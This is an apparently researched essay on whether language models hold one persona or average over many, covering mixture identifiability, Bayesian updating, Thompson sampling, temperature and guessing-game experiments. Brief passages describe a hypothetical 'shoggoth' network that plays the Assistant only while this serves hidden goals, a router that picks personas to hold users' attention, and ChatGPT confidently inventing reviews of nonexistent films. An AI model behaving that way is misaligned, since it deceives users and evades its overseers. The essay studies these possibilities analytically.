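Nardo (2023), in the forum essay *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, points out that one can write the same predictor as a weighted mixture in many ways. Suppose a prompt introduces the results of 100 coin tosses, and the model assigns 5 percent probability to all heads, 5 percent to all tails, and spreads the other 90 percent evenly over every possible sequence. The natural description is a mixture of a fair coin and two rigged ones, but a single peculiar process, or a mixture of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses that each fix one sequence, would give identical probabilities. Without a rule for choosing among these descriptions, Nardo concludes, the theory that a model mixes simulated worlds is "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary".

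The same thing happens with personas A and B, who answer "yes" with probability 0.9 and 0.1 and have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Let D be a speaker who turns out to be A nine times in ten and B otherwise, and let E be a speaker who is equally likely to be either. Give D and E a weight of one half each. For any text x,

½ × [0.9 P(x | A) + 0.1 P(x | B)] + ½ × [0.5 P(x | A) + 0.5 P(x | B)] = 0.7 P(x | A) + 0.3 P(x | B)

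so the two mixtures agree on texts of every length. The table gives each persona's probability that the next answer is "yes".

| Answers so far | A | B | Average of A and B | D | E | Average of D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| One "yes" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.82 | 0.864 |
| One "no" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.265 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.265 |

D and E count as hypotheses, even if they look like a trick, because each gives a definite probability for the next answer after any history, and the definition requires nothing more.

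The choice of pair changes how one would describe a conversation. After three "yes" answers, A has a weight of 0.9994, so the conversation seems to have settled on one speaker. In the other description, D has a weight of 0.64, and further yeses will never raise it above 0.643. Someone who thinks in terms of D and E would therefore say that the same model, with the same transcript, still has two personas in play. This doesn't affect the averaging view's predictions about text, which are the same under either description. The claim that the model has picked a particular persona is harder to defend, because it requires a fact about which mixture is the right one.

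### What could single out one mixture

One answer is to choose whichever mixture helps people most. By this criterion, a model writing a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero contains a Caesar as long as historians of the late Roman Republic are the best people to predict it. Nardo thinks this is good advice about whom to consult but wants something objective in the model. The hope of finding it comes from quantum mechanics, where physicists face a similar choice among ways of writing a state as a sum, called the preferred-basis problem. The essay gives no solution, but it mentions one property Nardo planned to use, that a persona's weight stays the same on average as the next token arrives. This property can't settle the choice alone, because any mixture updated by Bayes' rule has it. For example, D's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.621 after a "yes" and to 0.265 after a "no", and the average, 0.66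 × 0.621 + 0.34 × 0.265, is again 0.5.

Statisticians have exact results for a stricter kind of persona, one that answers each question independently and at a fixed rate. D doesn't qualify, because its chance of saying "yes" rises from 0.82 to 0.89 after its first "yes". *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Scott, 2015) proves that 2m − 1 observations from the same source are enough to determine a mixture of m sources uniquely, and that 2m − 2 sometimes are not. Identifying a mixture of two personas therefore requires three answers from the same persona. With only two answers, A and B can't be distinguished from a pair in which one persona says "yes" 98 percent of the time and has a weight of 0.568, and the other says it 24 percent of the time and has a weight of 0.432. Both pairs give a first "yes" a probability of 0.66 and two yeses a probability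 of 0.57, but the probability of three yeses is 0.511 for A and B and 0.540 for the new pair.

The general bound for a hundred personas is 199 observations, but it drops sharply if the personas are different enough. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that (2m − 1)/(k − 1) observations suffice for m sources when every set of k sources is linearly independent, meaning that no source in the set is a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights. If all hundred personas are independent, three observations are enough. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) notes that two are enough under a stronger condition, which holds, for example, when each persona has an expression that none of the others ever uses. Whole sentences might meet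 these conditions, but yes-or-no answers cannot when there are three or more personas.

The problem is the assumption that answers are independent. People respond to what they have already said, and a rule that excludes D also excludes anyone who changes their mind during a conversation.

It may be more realistic to require that the same personas account for many prompts, with only the weights changing. Suppose a second prompt calls for 95 percent A and 5 percent B. No weighting of D and E can produce that, because A's share of any mixture of the two lies between 50 and 90 percent. A and B can account for both prompts. Over a wide range of prompts, this requirement favours personas that can't be made by blending others, provided that each persona appears almost unmixed on some prompts.

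The network's internal activity might also give a reason to prefer one mixture. Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* extracted a pattern of activity for each of 275 character types, from editor to jester to ghost, in three open-weight models. Such patterns could supply a basis found in the network rather than invented, although the researchers had to name the characters first. The paper also describes the Assistant itself as an amalgam of many archetypes. *The persona selection model* reports that even the internal direction for a single trait, "evil", breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Personas therefore look more like positions in a space with many dimensions than items on a list, and their number depends on how finely one divides the space.

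Even if exactly one mixture were correct, its components might not be characters, because a single hypothesis can cover a whole cast, including both Caesar and Cicero. Nardo first called the components simulacra but later withdrew the name for this reason.

### Predicting well and generating badly

The forum essay *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* argues that we should drop talk of simulation and ask what the model would predict next. Its example is a news story that opens with the US senator John McCain tending bar in a seedy nightclub. On a quick check, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 seemed to assign about 90 percent probability to the story coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Even a model that assigned 100 percent presumably could not identify which staff writer wrote the story or when it ran, so it isn't simulating any one person when it continues the story.

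This counts against the strong version of the one-persona view, but hardly against averaging. A defender of the simulator view replied that "simulation" had always meant a distribution over worlds, which narrows as the text gets more specific. The critic agreed that this was the correct reading of Janus's essay and said the complaint was about how people used the word.

The essay's second, more fundamental problem is that a model with low training loss can still produce arbitrary text when sampled. Suppose a good language model is changed to give a 1 percent probability at every step to a marker token that never occurs in the training text, with all other probabilities scaled down to make room. The loss per token rises by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01, but a sample of 1,000 tokens will contain the marker with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996. After the marker appears, the model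 could produce anything without further affecting its training loss, because no training document contains the marker.

A second construction adds nothing to the training loss, even at the start. In it, every document begins with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the 30 random tokens after them. A hash is easy to check but practically impossible to work backwards from, so a model writing such a document from scratch would fail to produce a match. It could then detect the mismatch, recognise the text as its own, and behave in a way that training had never shaped.

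Both cases are contrived, and nothing in ordinary training encourages a model to add a marker like that. The essay also concedes that a perfect predictor would generate text with the same distribution as its training data. But real models are imperfect, and they sometimes fall into repetitive loops that almost no human author would write. The essay suggests, without much confidence, that these loops are probably an example of the gap. If it is right, the pre-training argument for averaging gets weaker as a sample gets longer, because low loss is evidence of how the model handles human text, and a model deep into a long sample is mostly reading text it generated itself.

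Some commenters preferred to keep the word "simulator" anyway, because it separates the network from the characters it writes. People who speak only of a predictor tend to ask whether GPT wants to minimise its loss. That is a reasonable defence of the word, but it doesn't show that the network contains a set of characters.

### Honest characters and films that don't exist

Invented facts pose a more practical problem. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* describes asking ChatGPT to review nonexistent films as famously truthful characters, including Spock from *Star Trek*. An honest character should say that the films don't exist, or at least admit to not having seen them, but ChatGPT wrote confident reviews. It also made up details about an imaginary website once the user asked it to compare the site with another imaginary one.

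According to the essay, next-token prediction explains this better. People who haven't seen a film rarely say so in online discussions, and hardly anyone asks about a film that was never made. Questions about films are therefore usually followed by answers, and a model trained on those discussions supplies one.

Commenters had two good replies. The first was that ChatGPT was simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. Spock is already fictional, so it is unclear why he should be limited to films from the real world, and asking for a review more or less implies that the reviewer has watched the film. The second was that the model simulates a skewed sample of people, those who had something to say. This reply restates the essay's own explanation in terms of hypotheses.

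The replies rescue the persona account, but only after the fact. Someone reasoning from Spock's honesty would have predicted the wrong output. The commenter who proposed the alternative world admitted that such a reframing is possible in essentially every case. A persona can fit any text if there is enough freedom to choose its world, just as D and E could stand in for A and B given enough freedom to choose the mixture. Predicting invented facts in advance requires knowing how the model weighs "the film exists" against "the user is mistaken", which can't be determined from the character alone.

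### Something besides the persona

The objections so far apply equally to base models and chatbots. Post-training may also give the network goals or habits of its own that don't belong to any of its characters. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, each of which would change what it means to ask whether a model samples or averages.

The *operating-system* picture extends the simulator view to chatbots. In this picture, the network is a neutral engine, and any apparent pursuit of goals comes from the persona. Post-training may change the simulated world or add something simple, such as a filter on sexual content, without giving the engine goals of its own. If this picture is right, sampling and averaging are still the right alternatives, and the only adjustment needed is for the filter.

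The *router* picture adds a small mechanism that chooses which persona speaks. If developers train a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network might learn to search through its personas for one that holds the user's attention, even though none of them has that aim. Each passage would still read as the work of some persona. Neither of the two standard descriptions covers this case, because the model picks a persona according to what training rewarded rather than the posterior weights, and the router could choose again at any point.

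AI researchers often draw a language model as a *shoggoth*, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network is itself an agent with alien goals, and it plays the Assistant for as long as doing so serves those goals. The weights on personas would then describe only the character the network plays. They might predict ordinary conversations perfectly but fail in the unusual situation where the network had a reason to stop playing the Assistant.

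The way post-trained models behave outside the Assistant's turns rules out the simplest picture of a pure text predictor. In one experiment, a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and the message breaks off just before the result. When heads meant a harmless probability puzzle and tails meant a request for help with mass poisoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants of the set-up, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The model was completing the user's message, and the Assistant's preference between the tasks should not affect how the coin lands.

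This result is compatible with each picture. The network itself may have come to share the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may affect every character the network writes, or the network may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Other evidence counts against a strong shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model might. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter.

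*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (April 2026) tests more directly whether the model predicts what a character called Qwen would say or is that character. The researchers trained it on some 20,000 synthetic documents stating that Qwen holds a certain false belief. A model that had learned the truth and was only predicting the character should state the false belief when told that it is Qwen, but not when told that it is Claude. This mostly happened, to a moderate degree, for obscure, harmless errors in biochemistry. It happened much less for dangerous errors, such as a mistake about when a toxic gas can form. Neutral prediction would not explain this difference.

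In a related experiment, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and also that Qwen's knowledge ends in October 2024. The model then cited that cutoff and declined to answer 5 percent of the time when told it was Qwen, 2 percent when told it was Claude, and 17 percent when told to role-play Qwen. This is slight evidence of a predictor separate from its character, but the model may just have treated "You are Qwen" as an instruction to play the role. The researchers conclude that the persona alone describes this model fairly well.

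Heavy post-training might also leave a model with few other personas to weigh. *What would it mean if assistants are privileged* reports an informal trial in which two models had to continue the user's side of a chat. Qwen 3 32B could still write as a user, in broken English or in a childlike voice, although phrases from its reasoning style, such as "hmm", appeared in the text. Gemma 4 31B mostly couldn't, and instead repeated one word endlessly or wrote like the Assistant. The essay also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a user mentions taking either a normal dose of a painkiller or a dangerous overdose. While still reading that sentence, the post-trained model had internal signals for "safe" or "dangerous", whereas the base model had signals such as "pain" in both cases. If the post-trained model reads a user's words as preparation for the Assistant's reply, then it is wrong to describe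 the user and the Assistant as two personas on an equal footing.

### Identity as a self-model

Researchers studying AI self-models in 2026 objected to the idea that a model narrows down a set of hypotheses about itself. People infer who they are partly from evidence, such as their past behavior, but they don't find an identity by crossing personalities off a fixed list. They form a picture of themselves, act on it, and revise it when they notice that it is inconsistent. On this account, AI systems do something similar. A system may identify with its weights, its character, a single conversation or a whole series of models, and what it identifies with affects how it behaves. Bayes' rule can only shift probability among hypotheses that already had some, so it seems a poor description of a system that works out a new conception of itself.

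*Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* tests part of this picture. It gave five models an identity in the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, and asked them to rate how much they would like to switch to others. Some of the identities contained planted contradictions. Over 4,200 trials, every coherent identity scored higher on average than its contradictory version. But models that started with a contradictory identity gave it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups. Most of these set-ups involved GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, which always preferred the identity they had been given. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed the contradictions and rejected them. With its own assigned identity only, it sometimes argued that they were a strength, or set the contradictory sentences aside as a trick and kept the rest.

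That last detail looks more like someone defending a self-image than a reader weighing candidates, but it isn't decisive. The system prompt is evidence about who is speaking, so a predictor should favour the identity it describes, and plenty of human authors have defended inconsistent views of themselves. The essay itself suggests that Opus 4.6's rationalisations may be a sensible way to reduce prediction error under a muddled prompt. A character who reflects and changes is also a valid hypothesis, because a hypothesis may depend on the whole history. But that reply only redescribes the behaviour unless someone specifies the candidate characters before the conversation starts and then predicts which contradictions the model will defend and which it will give up.

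## When sampling and averaging produce the same text

One program averages over personas, and another draws one persona and keeps it. If both have the same hypotheses and weights, they produce any given text with equal probability at temperature 1, so nobody can tell from a transcript which program wrote it. The short proof also shows what an experiment must change for the two descriptions to predict different results.

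### The proof

Let M(x) be the probability that the one-persona program writes the text x. It draws hypothesis h with probability P(h) and then writes x with probability P(x | h), so

M(x) = Σ P(h) × P(x | h)

The averaging program works one token at a time. After the text x, it gives the next token t the probability Σ P(h | x) × P(t | x, h). The posterior weight P(h | x) equals P(h) × P(x | h) / M(x), because M(x) is the sum at the bottom of Bayes' rule. Under any single hypothesis, the probability of x times the probability of t after x is the probability of the longer text xt. The averaging program's probability for the next token is therefore

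P(t | x) = Σ P(h) × P(xt | h) / M(x) = M(xt) / M(x)

The chain rule says that the probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. For a text of three tokens, abc, the product is

M(a) × M(ab) / M(a) × M(abc) / M(ab) = M(abc)

Everything cancels except the last term, whatever the length of the text. In the example of personas A and B, averaging gives two "yes" answers a probability of 0.66 × 0.864 = 0.57. Drawing one persona gives the same probability, 0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.57.

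Sampling and averaging produce the same text only if the weights are updated after each answer. A program that drew a new persona from the original weights for each answer would answer "yes" twice with probability 0.66², or about 0.436.

| Two answers | Averaging, or one persona held | Fresh persona from the original weights each time |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.57 | 0.436 |
| yes, no | 0.09 | 0.224 |
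| no, yes | 0.09 | 0.224 |
| no, no | 0.25 | 0.116 |

A program could also draw a new persona for each answer from the updated weights. Its chance of saying "yes" at each step is again the weighted average, so it produces each text with the same probability as the other two programs. After a first "yes", it would draw B about one time in 22, even if A had given that "yes". Because the probabilities match, a reader can't tell from a transcript whether one persona was in place throughout or the persona kept changing.

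A Pólya urn is a simple example of the same result. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Now suppose someone picks a coin's chance of landing heads at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then flips the coin twice. The chance of two heads is also 1/3. If red counts as heads, the two procedures give the same probabilities for sequences of every length, even though the urn procedure never involves picking a coin's chance of heads. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) describes Pólya urns as one way of generating data that a statistician has not yet observed.

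*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2021) recounts a converse to this result that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. If reordering a program's outcomes never changes their joint probability, the outcomes have the same probabilities as if the program had first drawn a hidden hypothesis and then generated each outcome independently from that hypothesis. The theorem doesn't imply that the program contains such a hypothesis.

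### Why the weights stay put on average

As Nardo noted, a persona's weight stays the same on average while a model writes. A's weight starts at 0.7, for instance, and its expected value after one answer is 0.66 × 0.955 + 0.34 × 0.206 = 0.7. For any hypothesis, summing over the possible next tokens gives

Σ P(t | x) × P(h | xt) = Σ P(h | x) × P(t | x, h) = P(h | x)

The last step holds because each hypothesis's probabilities for the next token add up to one. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Researchers have used this property to test whether real models update as Bayes' rule requires.

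Over a long individual run, A's weight approaches either one or zero. Since the average across runs has to stay at 0.7, A ends up dominant in 70 percent of long runs and B in 30 percent. After ten answers, B already has more than 97 percent of the weight in just under 30 percent of runs.

Fong and colleagues trace the general result to a 1949 theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob. One can draw a hypothesis directly from the posterior, or generate data from the averaged predictions, one observation at a time, and see which hypothesis the posterior weights converge on. Under mild conditions, both methods pick each hypothesis with the same probability.

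Fong and colleagues illustrate this with ten measurements from a bell curve whose true mean is 2. From these, the best estimate of the mean was 1.84, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. They then generated 1,000 more measurements from the model's predictions, and repeated this many times. The mean converged to a different value in each run, and the spread of these values closely matched the original uncertainty. The values centred on 1.84 rather than 2 because generated data contain no new information about the true mean.

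The same goes for a chatbot's character. Late in a conversation, B may have 99.9 percent of the weight entirely because of a few early draws. That doesn't show that B was the better reading of the prompt, or that the chatbot would be B if someone ran the prompt again.

### From predicting a speaker to choosing an action

The hypotheses so far describe speakers to imitate. They could instead describe tasks, with the model predicting what an expert who knew the task would do. In the earlier game of guessing the speaker's next answer, such an expert would guess "yes" for A and "no" for B. Write a\*(h) for the best action under hypothesis h. The averaged prediction of the expert's action is

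P(a | x) = Σ P(h | x) × [a = a\*(h)]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. For "yes", this gives 0.7. A program that draws its guess from these probabilities is doing Thompson sampling, although it never has to draw a hypothesis explicitly.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a network on this principle in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, each task was a set of five slot machines with noisy payouts. The network saw a record of up to 500 past plays and learned to predict which machine had the highest average payout. Training never rewarded the network for trying a machine to learn about its payouts. The researchers then gave it new sets of machines and an empty record, and drew each choice from its predicted probabilities. It did about as well as standard algorithms designed for exploration, including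 Thompson sampling. The network explored because it was uncertain which machine was best, so random draws from its predictions produced varied choices.

Lee and colleagues also prove a version of the equivalence for tasks with several steps. One program draws a task from the posterior and follows the best plan for it. The other draws each step from the averaged prediction of the expert's next step, given the steps it has already taken. Each sequence of steps has the same probability under both programs. The theorem assumes that the network has learned its training distribution perfectly and that whoever chose the actions in the record had no inside knowledge of the task. With such knowledge, their choices would themselves be clues to the task.

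Another route to Thompson sampling has the model predict outcomes rather than actions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, apply it to choosing news articles for readers. Imagine a table with a row for each reader and a column for each article, where each cell records whether that reader would click on that article. The program knows only the cells for articles it has already shown. For each new reader, it goes through these steps:

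1. A network fills in the missing cells of each column one by one, taking into account the real and imagined clicks already in that column.
2. The program finds the rule for choosing articles that works best on the completed table, and applies it to the current reader.
3. It records the real click or non-click, discards the imagined ones and starts again.

By Doob's theorem, filling in a long column amounts to drawing a hypothesis about the article's appeal, so choosing the best article in the completed table is Thompson sampling. *Posterior Sampling via Autoregressive Generation*, an earlier paper by the same group, points out that averaging many separate predictions of the next click instead does not work. If an article's readers click at the rate at which A or B produces "yes", with the usual weights, those predictions average 0.66, a rate that neither hypothesis allows. A program that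 uses such averages always shows the article that currently looks best and never explores.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best rule fitted to the true table. If Δ is the average regret per decision, then

Δ ≤ √(|A| × H / 2T) + √(2 × (ℓ(p) − ℓ(p\*)))

Here |A| is the number of articles, T is the number of readers, and H is the entropy of the best rule's choices, which measures how uncertain those choices are before any clicks come in. ℓ(p) is the network's expected log loss over the whole table, and ℓ(p\*) is the loss of a perfect predictor. One part of the regret shrinks as readers arrive, and the other depends on how well the network predicts. With ten articles, 500 readers and one article that is best for everybody, the first part is at most 0.15 clicks per reader.

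The second part does not shrink with time, and it can be large. Suppose half of all articles behave like A and half like B, but the network gives A a weight of 0.7. Over a long column, this adds about 0.087 to the loss per article, or 0.87 for ten articles, which makes the second part about 1.32. Regret can't exceed 1 when each reader clicks at most once, so the formula then guarantees nothing. In experiments, though, the method had lower regret than three simpler ways of using the same network, both in an artificial task and in one built from real news data. Networks with lower prediction loss also led to lower regret, as the formula suggests.

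### Holding a draw and redrawing it

In tasks with several steps, a program that uses Thompson sampling has to decide how long to keep each draw. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, keep it for a whole episode, meaning one attempt at the task. At the start of each episode, their algorithm draws one complete description of the environment, works out the best plan for it and follows that plan to the end. If S is the number of possible situations, A the number of actions, τ the length of an episode and T the total number of steps, the expected total regret is at most of the order of

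τS√(AT log(SAT))

Apart from the logarithm, this grows only with the square root of T, so the average loss per step falls toward zero. The proof uses the fact that, given everything observed so far, the drawn environment and the real one have the same probability distribution. On average, the best plan for the drawn environment would therefore earn as much reward there as the best plan for the real environment would earn in the real one. Any expected regret must come from differences between the two environments in what the plan encounters, and those encounters provide the data that correct the drawn environment's errors.

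Redrawing at every step can greatly slow learning. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor whose two ends are equally likely to hold a reward. If the agent draws "left" and keeps to it, it reaches the left end and learns where the reward is within one episode. If it redraws at every step, it wanders back and forth. With ten steps to each end and ten steps per episode, it has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of walking straight to the reward in any episode, and each extra step to the end halves that chance.

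As noted earlier, a program can redraw its persona at every token without changing its texts, because it treats each word it writes as evidence about the persona. When a language model's loop draws "yes", that word counts as evidence for A, so the next draw will probably be A again. But the agent's step to the left is no evidence that the reward is on the left, because its own random draw caused the step. The weights stay at one half each, so the next draw is as likely to send the agent back as to move it further left.

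The theorem of Lee and colleagues avoids this problem by having the network treat its earlier steps in the current episode as if an expert had taken them. An expert would step left only if the reward were there, so after one step to the left the network predicts another. After the episode ends, the steps join the record of past experience and no longer count as an expert's choices. An ordinary language model has a single transcript that doesn't separate the current episode from past experience. If it processes its own words the same way as anyone else's, it behaves as though it had sampled one hypothesis and kept it, but it also keeps treating an arbitrary choice as information.

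On multi-step tasks, the network that Lee and colleagues tested ignored its earlier steps in the current episode, which they describe as a convenient approximation. It still found hidden goals in a ten-by-ten grid faster than a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm. Redrawing a hypothesis at every step therefore does not always ruin performance. It does the most harm in tasks where only a long, consistent series of steps can reveal anything.

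Holding a single drawn hypothesis also means treating it as true, so the best plan under it never includes a step whose only purpose is to gather information. *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a family of problems in which the resulting loss, compared with the best possible strategy, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Russo and colleagues give a simpler example. One of 100 buttons pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An extra button pays at most one half, but the amount it pays reveals which of the 100 is the winner. Thompson sampling never presses the extra button, because under every hypothesis some other button pays more. Instead it tries the 100 buttons one at a time and needs about 50 attempts on average. Averaging over experts who already know the winner has the same weakness, because none of them would press the extra button.

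A language model can write down the hypothesis it samples. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths split the episode-by-episode method among three language models. One proposes a hypothesis that fits the system's current knowledge, another acts as well as possible on that hypothesis, and a third updates the knowledge afterwards. In one test, the word game Wordle, a hypothesis is a candidate for the hidden word. The one-hypothesis description is literally true of this system because the acting model's input text includes the hypothesis.

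### When the two programs differ

The proof compares single texts that the programs write at temperature 1, with weights that follow Bayes' rule and no new text from outside. Changing any of these conditions can make averaging distinguishable from holding one persona.

| Condition | Event | Averaging | One persona held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | Two "yes" answers | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Temperature 0.5 | Two "yes" answers | 0.771 | 0.683 |
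| Temperature 0 | Every answer is "no" | 0 | 0.3 |
| A user's remark favours B two to one | The next answer is "yes" | 0.531 | 0.66 |
| Two branches from one prompt | Both begin with "yes" | 0.436 | 0.57 |

At temperature 0.5, each program squares its probabilities and rescales them. For the averaging program, this raises the chance of a first "yes" from 0.66 to 0.790 and the chance of a second after it from 0.864 to 0.976, so the chance of two is 0.771. For the program that holds one persona, A's chance of a "yes" rises from 0.9 to 0.988 and B's falls from 0.1 to 0.012, but the program still draws A seven times in ten. Its chance of two is therefore 0.7 × 0.988² + 0.3 × 0.012² = 0.683.

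Lowering the temperature therefore makes the averaging program favour the likelier persona as well as the likelier words. At temperature 0.5, A dominates in about 81 percent of the program's long runs instead of 70 percent. At temperature zero, the averaging program always outputs "yes", whereas a program that had drawn B would always output "no". An ordinary sampling loop can't reproduce the 70–30 split at temperature zero because it has no separate step for drawing a persona.

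It also matters that the loop adjusts each token separately. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Squaring and rescaling the four probabilities in the example would give two "yes" answers a probability of 0.805. This kind of sharpening would give the same result for both programs, since they start with the same probabilities for whole texts. As *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) explains, ordinary temperature does not account for how a token affects the likelihood of later tokens.

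*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an example with two tokens, *a* and *b*. A text starts with *a* with probability 0.6, and the next token is then *a* with probability 0.9. After *b*, both tokens are equally likely. At temperature 0.5, about 31 percent of texts start with *b*. Sharpening whole texts instead lowers this to 21 percent, because no single text that starts with *b* is very likely.

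Low temperature can also make a model better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks to predict moves in online chess games, limiting one network's training data to players rated up to 1000 and another's to players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both networks played at a rating of about 1500. Their explanation is that low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose that in one position two players out of five would find the winning move and the other three would each make a different mistake. The averaged prediction gives the winning move 0.4 and each mistake 0.2. At temperature 1, the network plays the winning move as often as a randomly chosen player would, and at temperature zero it plays it every time. If the other three players would all make the same mistake, the network would make that mistake every time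 at temperature zero. For this reason, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) lists uncorrelated errors as a condition for the effect.

The chess result fits averaging, but low temperature would also help a program that imitated one player, by removing that player's random slips. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers attribute this to less variety in its training data. This supports averaging, because removing random slips should have helped this network too. But networks of this size may not be able to play much above 1500.

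The two programs can also produce different text when some of the text comes from a user. Suppose the user makes a remark that people are twice as likely to make to B as to A. The averaging program updates on it, so A's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.538 and the chance of a "yes" falls to 0.531. A program that drew its persona before the remark still says "yes" with probability 0.66. To match the averaging program, it would have to draw again after every user message. Users constantly say things that bear on who they are talking to, so "one persona per conversation" is a more substantial claim about real conversations than about text the model writes alone.

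If both programs use the same wrong weights, they still write the same unrealistic mixture of texts. Wrong updating makes their output differ. Suppose a network reacts too weakly to its own answers, so that each "yes" multiplies the odds of A by three instead of nine, and each "no" divides them by three. The probability of two "yes" answers falls to 0.528. "Yes, no" now has a probability of 0.132 and "no, yes" 0.153. Any speaker who answers at a fixed rate gives these two texts equal probability, so drawing one speaker from a set of them could not produce this difference. A's expected weight also drifts from 0.7 to 0.726 after one answer, so the weights are no longer a martingale.

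A researcher can also distinguish sampling from averaging by scoring an average answer rather than a sampled one. Suppose the researcher asks what percentage of the speaker's future answers will be "yes", and scores the estimate by its squared error. The true percentage is 90 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. Reporting the average, 66, gives an expected squared error of 1,344. Drawing a persona and reporting its percentage gives 2,688, twice as much. But a language model that writes its estimate at temperature 1 would write "90" or "10" whether it samples one hypothesis or averages over many, if those are the only numbers its hypotheses would write. The 66 appears only if a researcher calculates it from the model's probabilities, or if the network outputs a number directly instead of drawing tokens.

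Forking a transcript lets a researcher compare two continuations of the same prompt without changing how the model writes. If a program has already drawn its persona, both continuations share it, and they both begin with "yes" with probability 0.57, the chance that one persona says "yes" twice. The averaging program's continuations are independent once the prompt is fixed, so the probability is 0.66², or 0.436. Each continuation on its own has the same distribution under both programs, and only the agreement between continuations differs. This gap narrows quickly as evidence builds up. If the fork comes after one "yes", the probability that both continuations begin with another "yes" is 0.774 for the program that draws a persona and 0.746 for the one that averages.

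## Whether a model settles on a hidden choice before stating it

Hidden choices are easiest to test in guessing games, because the rules determine how a host with a secret would answer. Shanahan and colleagues used Twenty Questions to argue that a chatbot never picks an object, but they ran no trials. Several groups have since tested chatbots with secret numbers, words and illnesses.

### Where a chatbot could keep a secret

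A person who hosts a guessing game picks a number and remembers it. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) list the places where a chatbot might store such a number. The network's weights can't hold it because they stay fixed during a conversation and all users share them. The transcript goes back into the model at every turn, but the user can read it, so writing the number there would reveal it.

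The server also has a temporary store called the key-value cache, which keeps the intermediate results the network computes for each token so that later tokens can use them. The tokens and the weights completely determine what the cache contains, and the program uses chance only when it draws a token. Suppose a user writes "Think of a number from 1 to 10, but don't tell me", and the chatbot replies "Done". If the user repeats this 1,000 times, the cache is the same after every "Done", apart from tiny rounding errors. With no other difference between the runs, the secret number can't be 3 in some and 7 in others.

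The network could still settle on 7 every time it reads that request. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which a chatbot says it has picked rock, paper or scissors. The paper counts a hidden choice as a "thought" only if the visible text doesn't already determine it, which excludes reflexes and fixed biases. A habit of picking 7 wouldn't count as a thought, but it would still be a commitment in the sense used here, because the choice exists before the chatbot states it and constrains what comes next. The architecture rules out only an unwritten choice that varies between runs with the same text.

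### Asking about every number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. Each trial began with a request to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and a scripted reply saying that the model had done so. The researchers then asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?" They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers. An honest host with a secret says "yes" to exactly one number, so the ten probabilities of a "yes" should add up to one:

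Σ P("yes" | "Is it i?") = 1

For eleven of the models, the sum was below 0.05. They answered "no" almost every time, even though they had supposedly picked one of the ten numbers. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64, and only three models came within 0.2 of 1: the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 (0.98 and 1.195).

Huang and colleagues take the low sums as evidence that the eleven models hold no secret number. The sums also count against ideal averaging, because a model that averaged over the ten numbers would say "yes" to each with a probability equal to its weight, and the weights add up to one. The researchers suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess is to be right, and any single guess is probably wrong.

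"Yes" rates that sum to about one don't show that a model has picked a number. GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5 percent of trials, to 6 in 20 percent, to 8 in 12.5 percent, and to the other numbers less often. If someone copied one transcript ten times and asked about a different number in each copy, these rates imply exactly one "yes" only 49 percent of the time, none 24 percent of the time, and two or more 27 percent of the time. The sum was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20, so the value near one for ten numbers looks like a coincidence.

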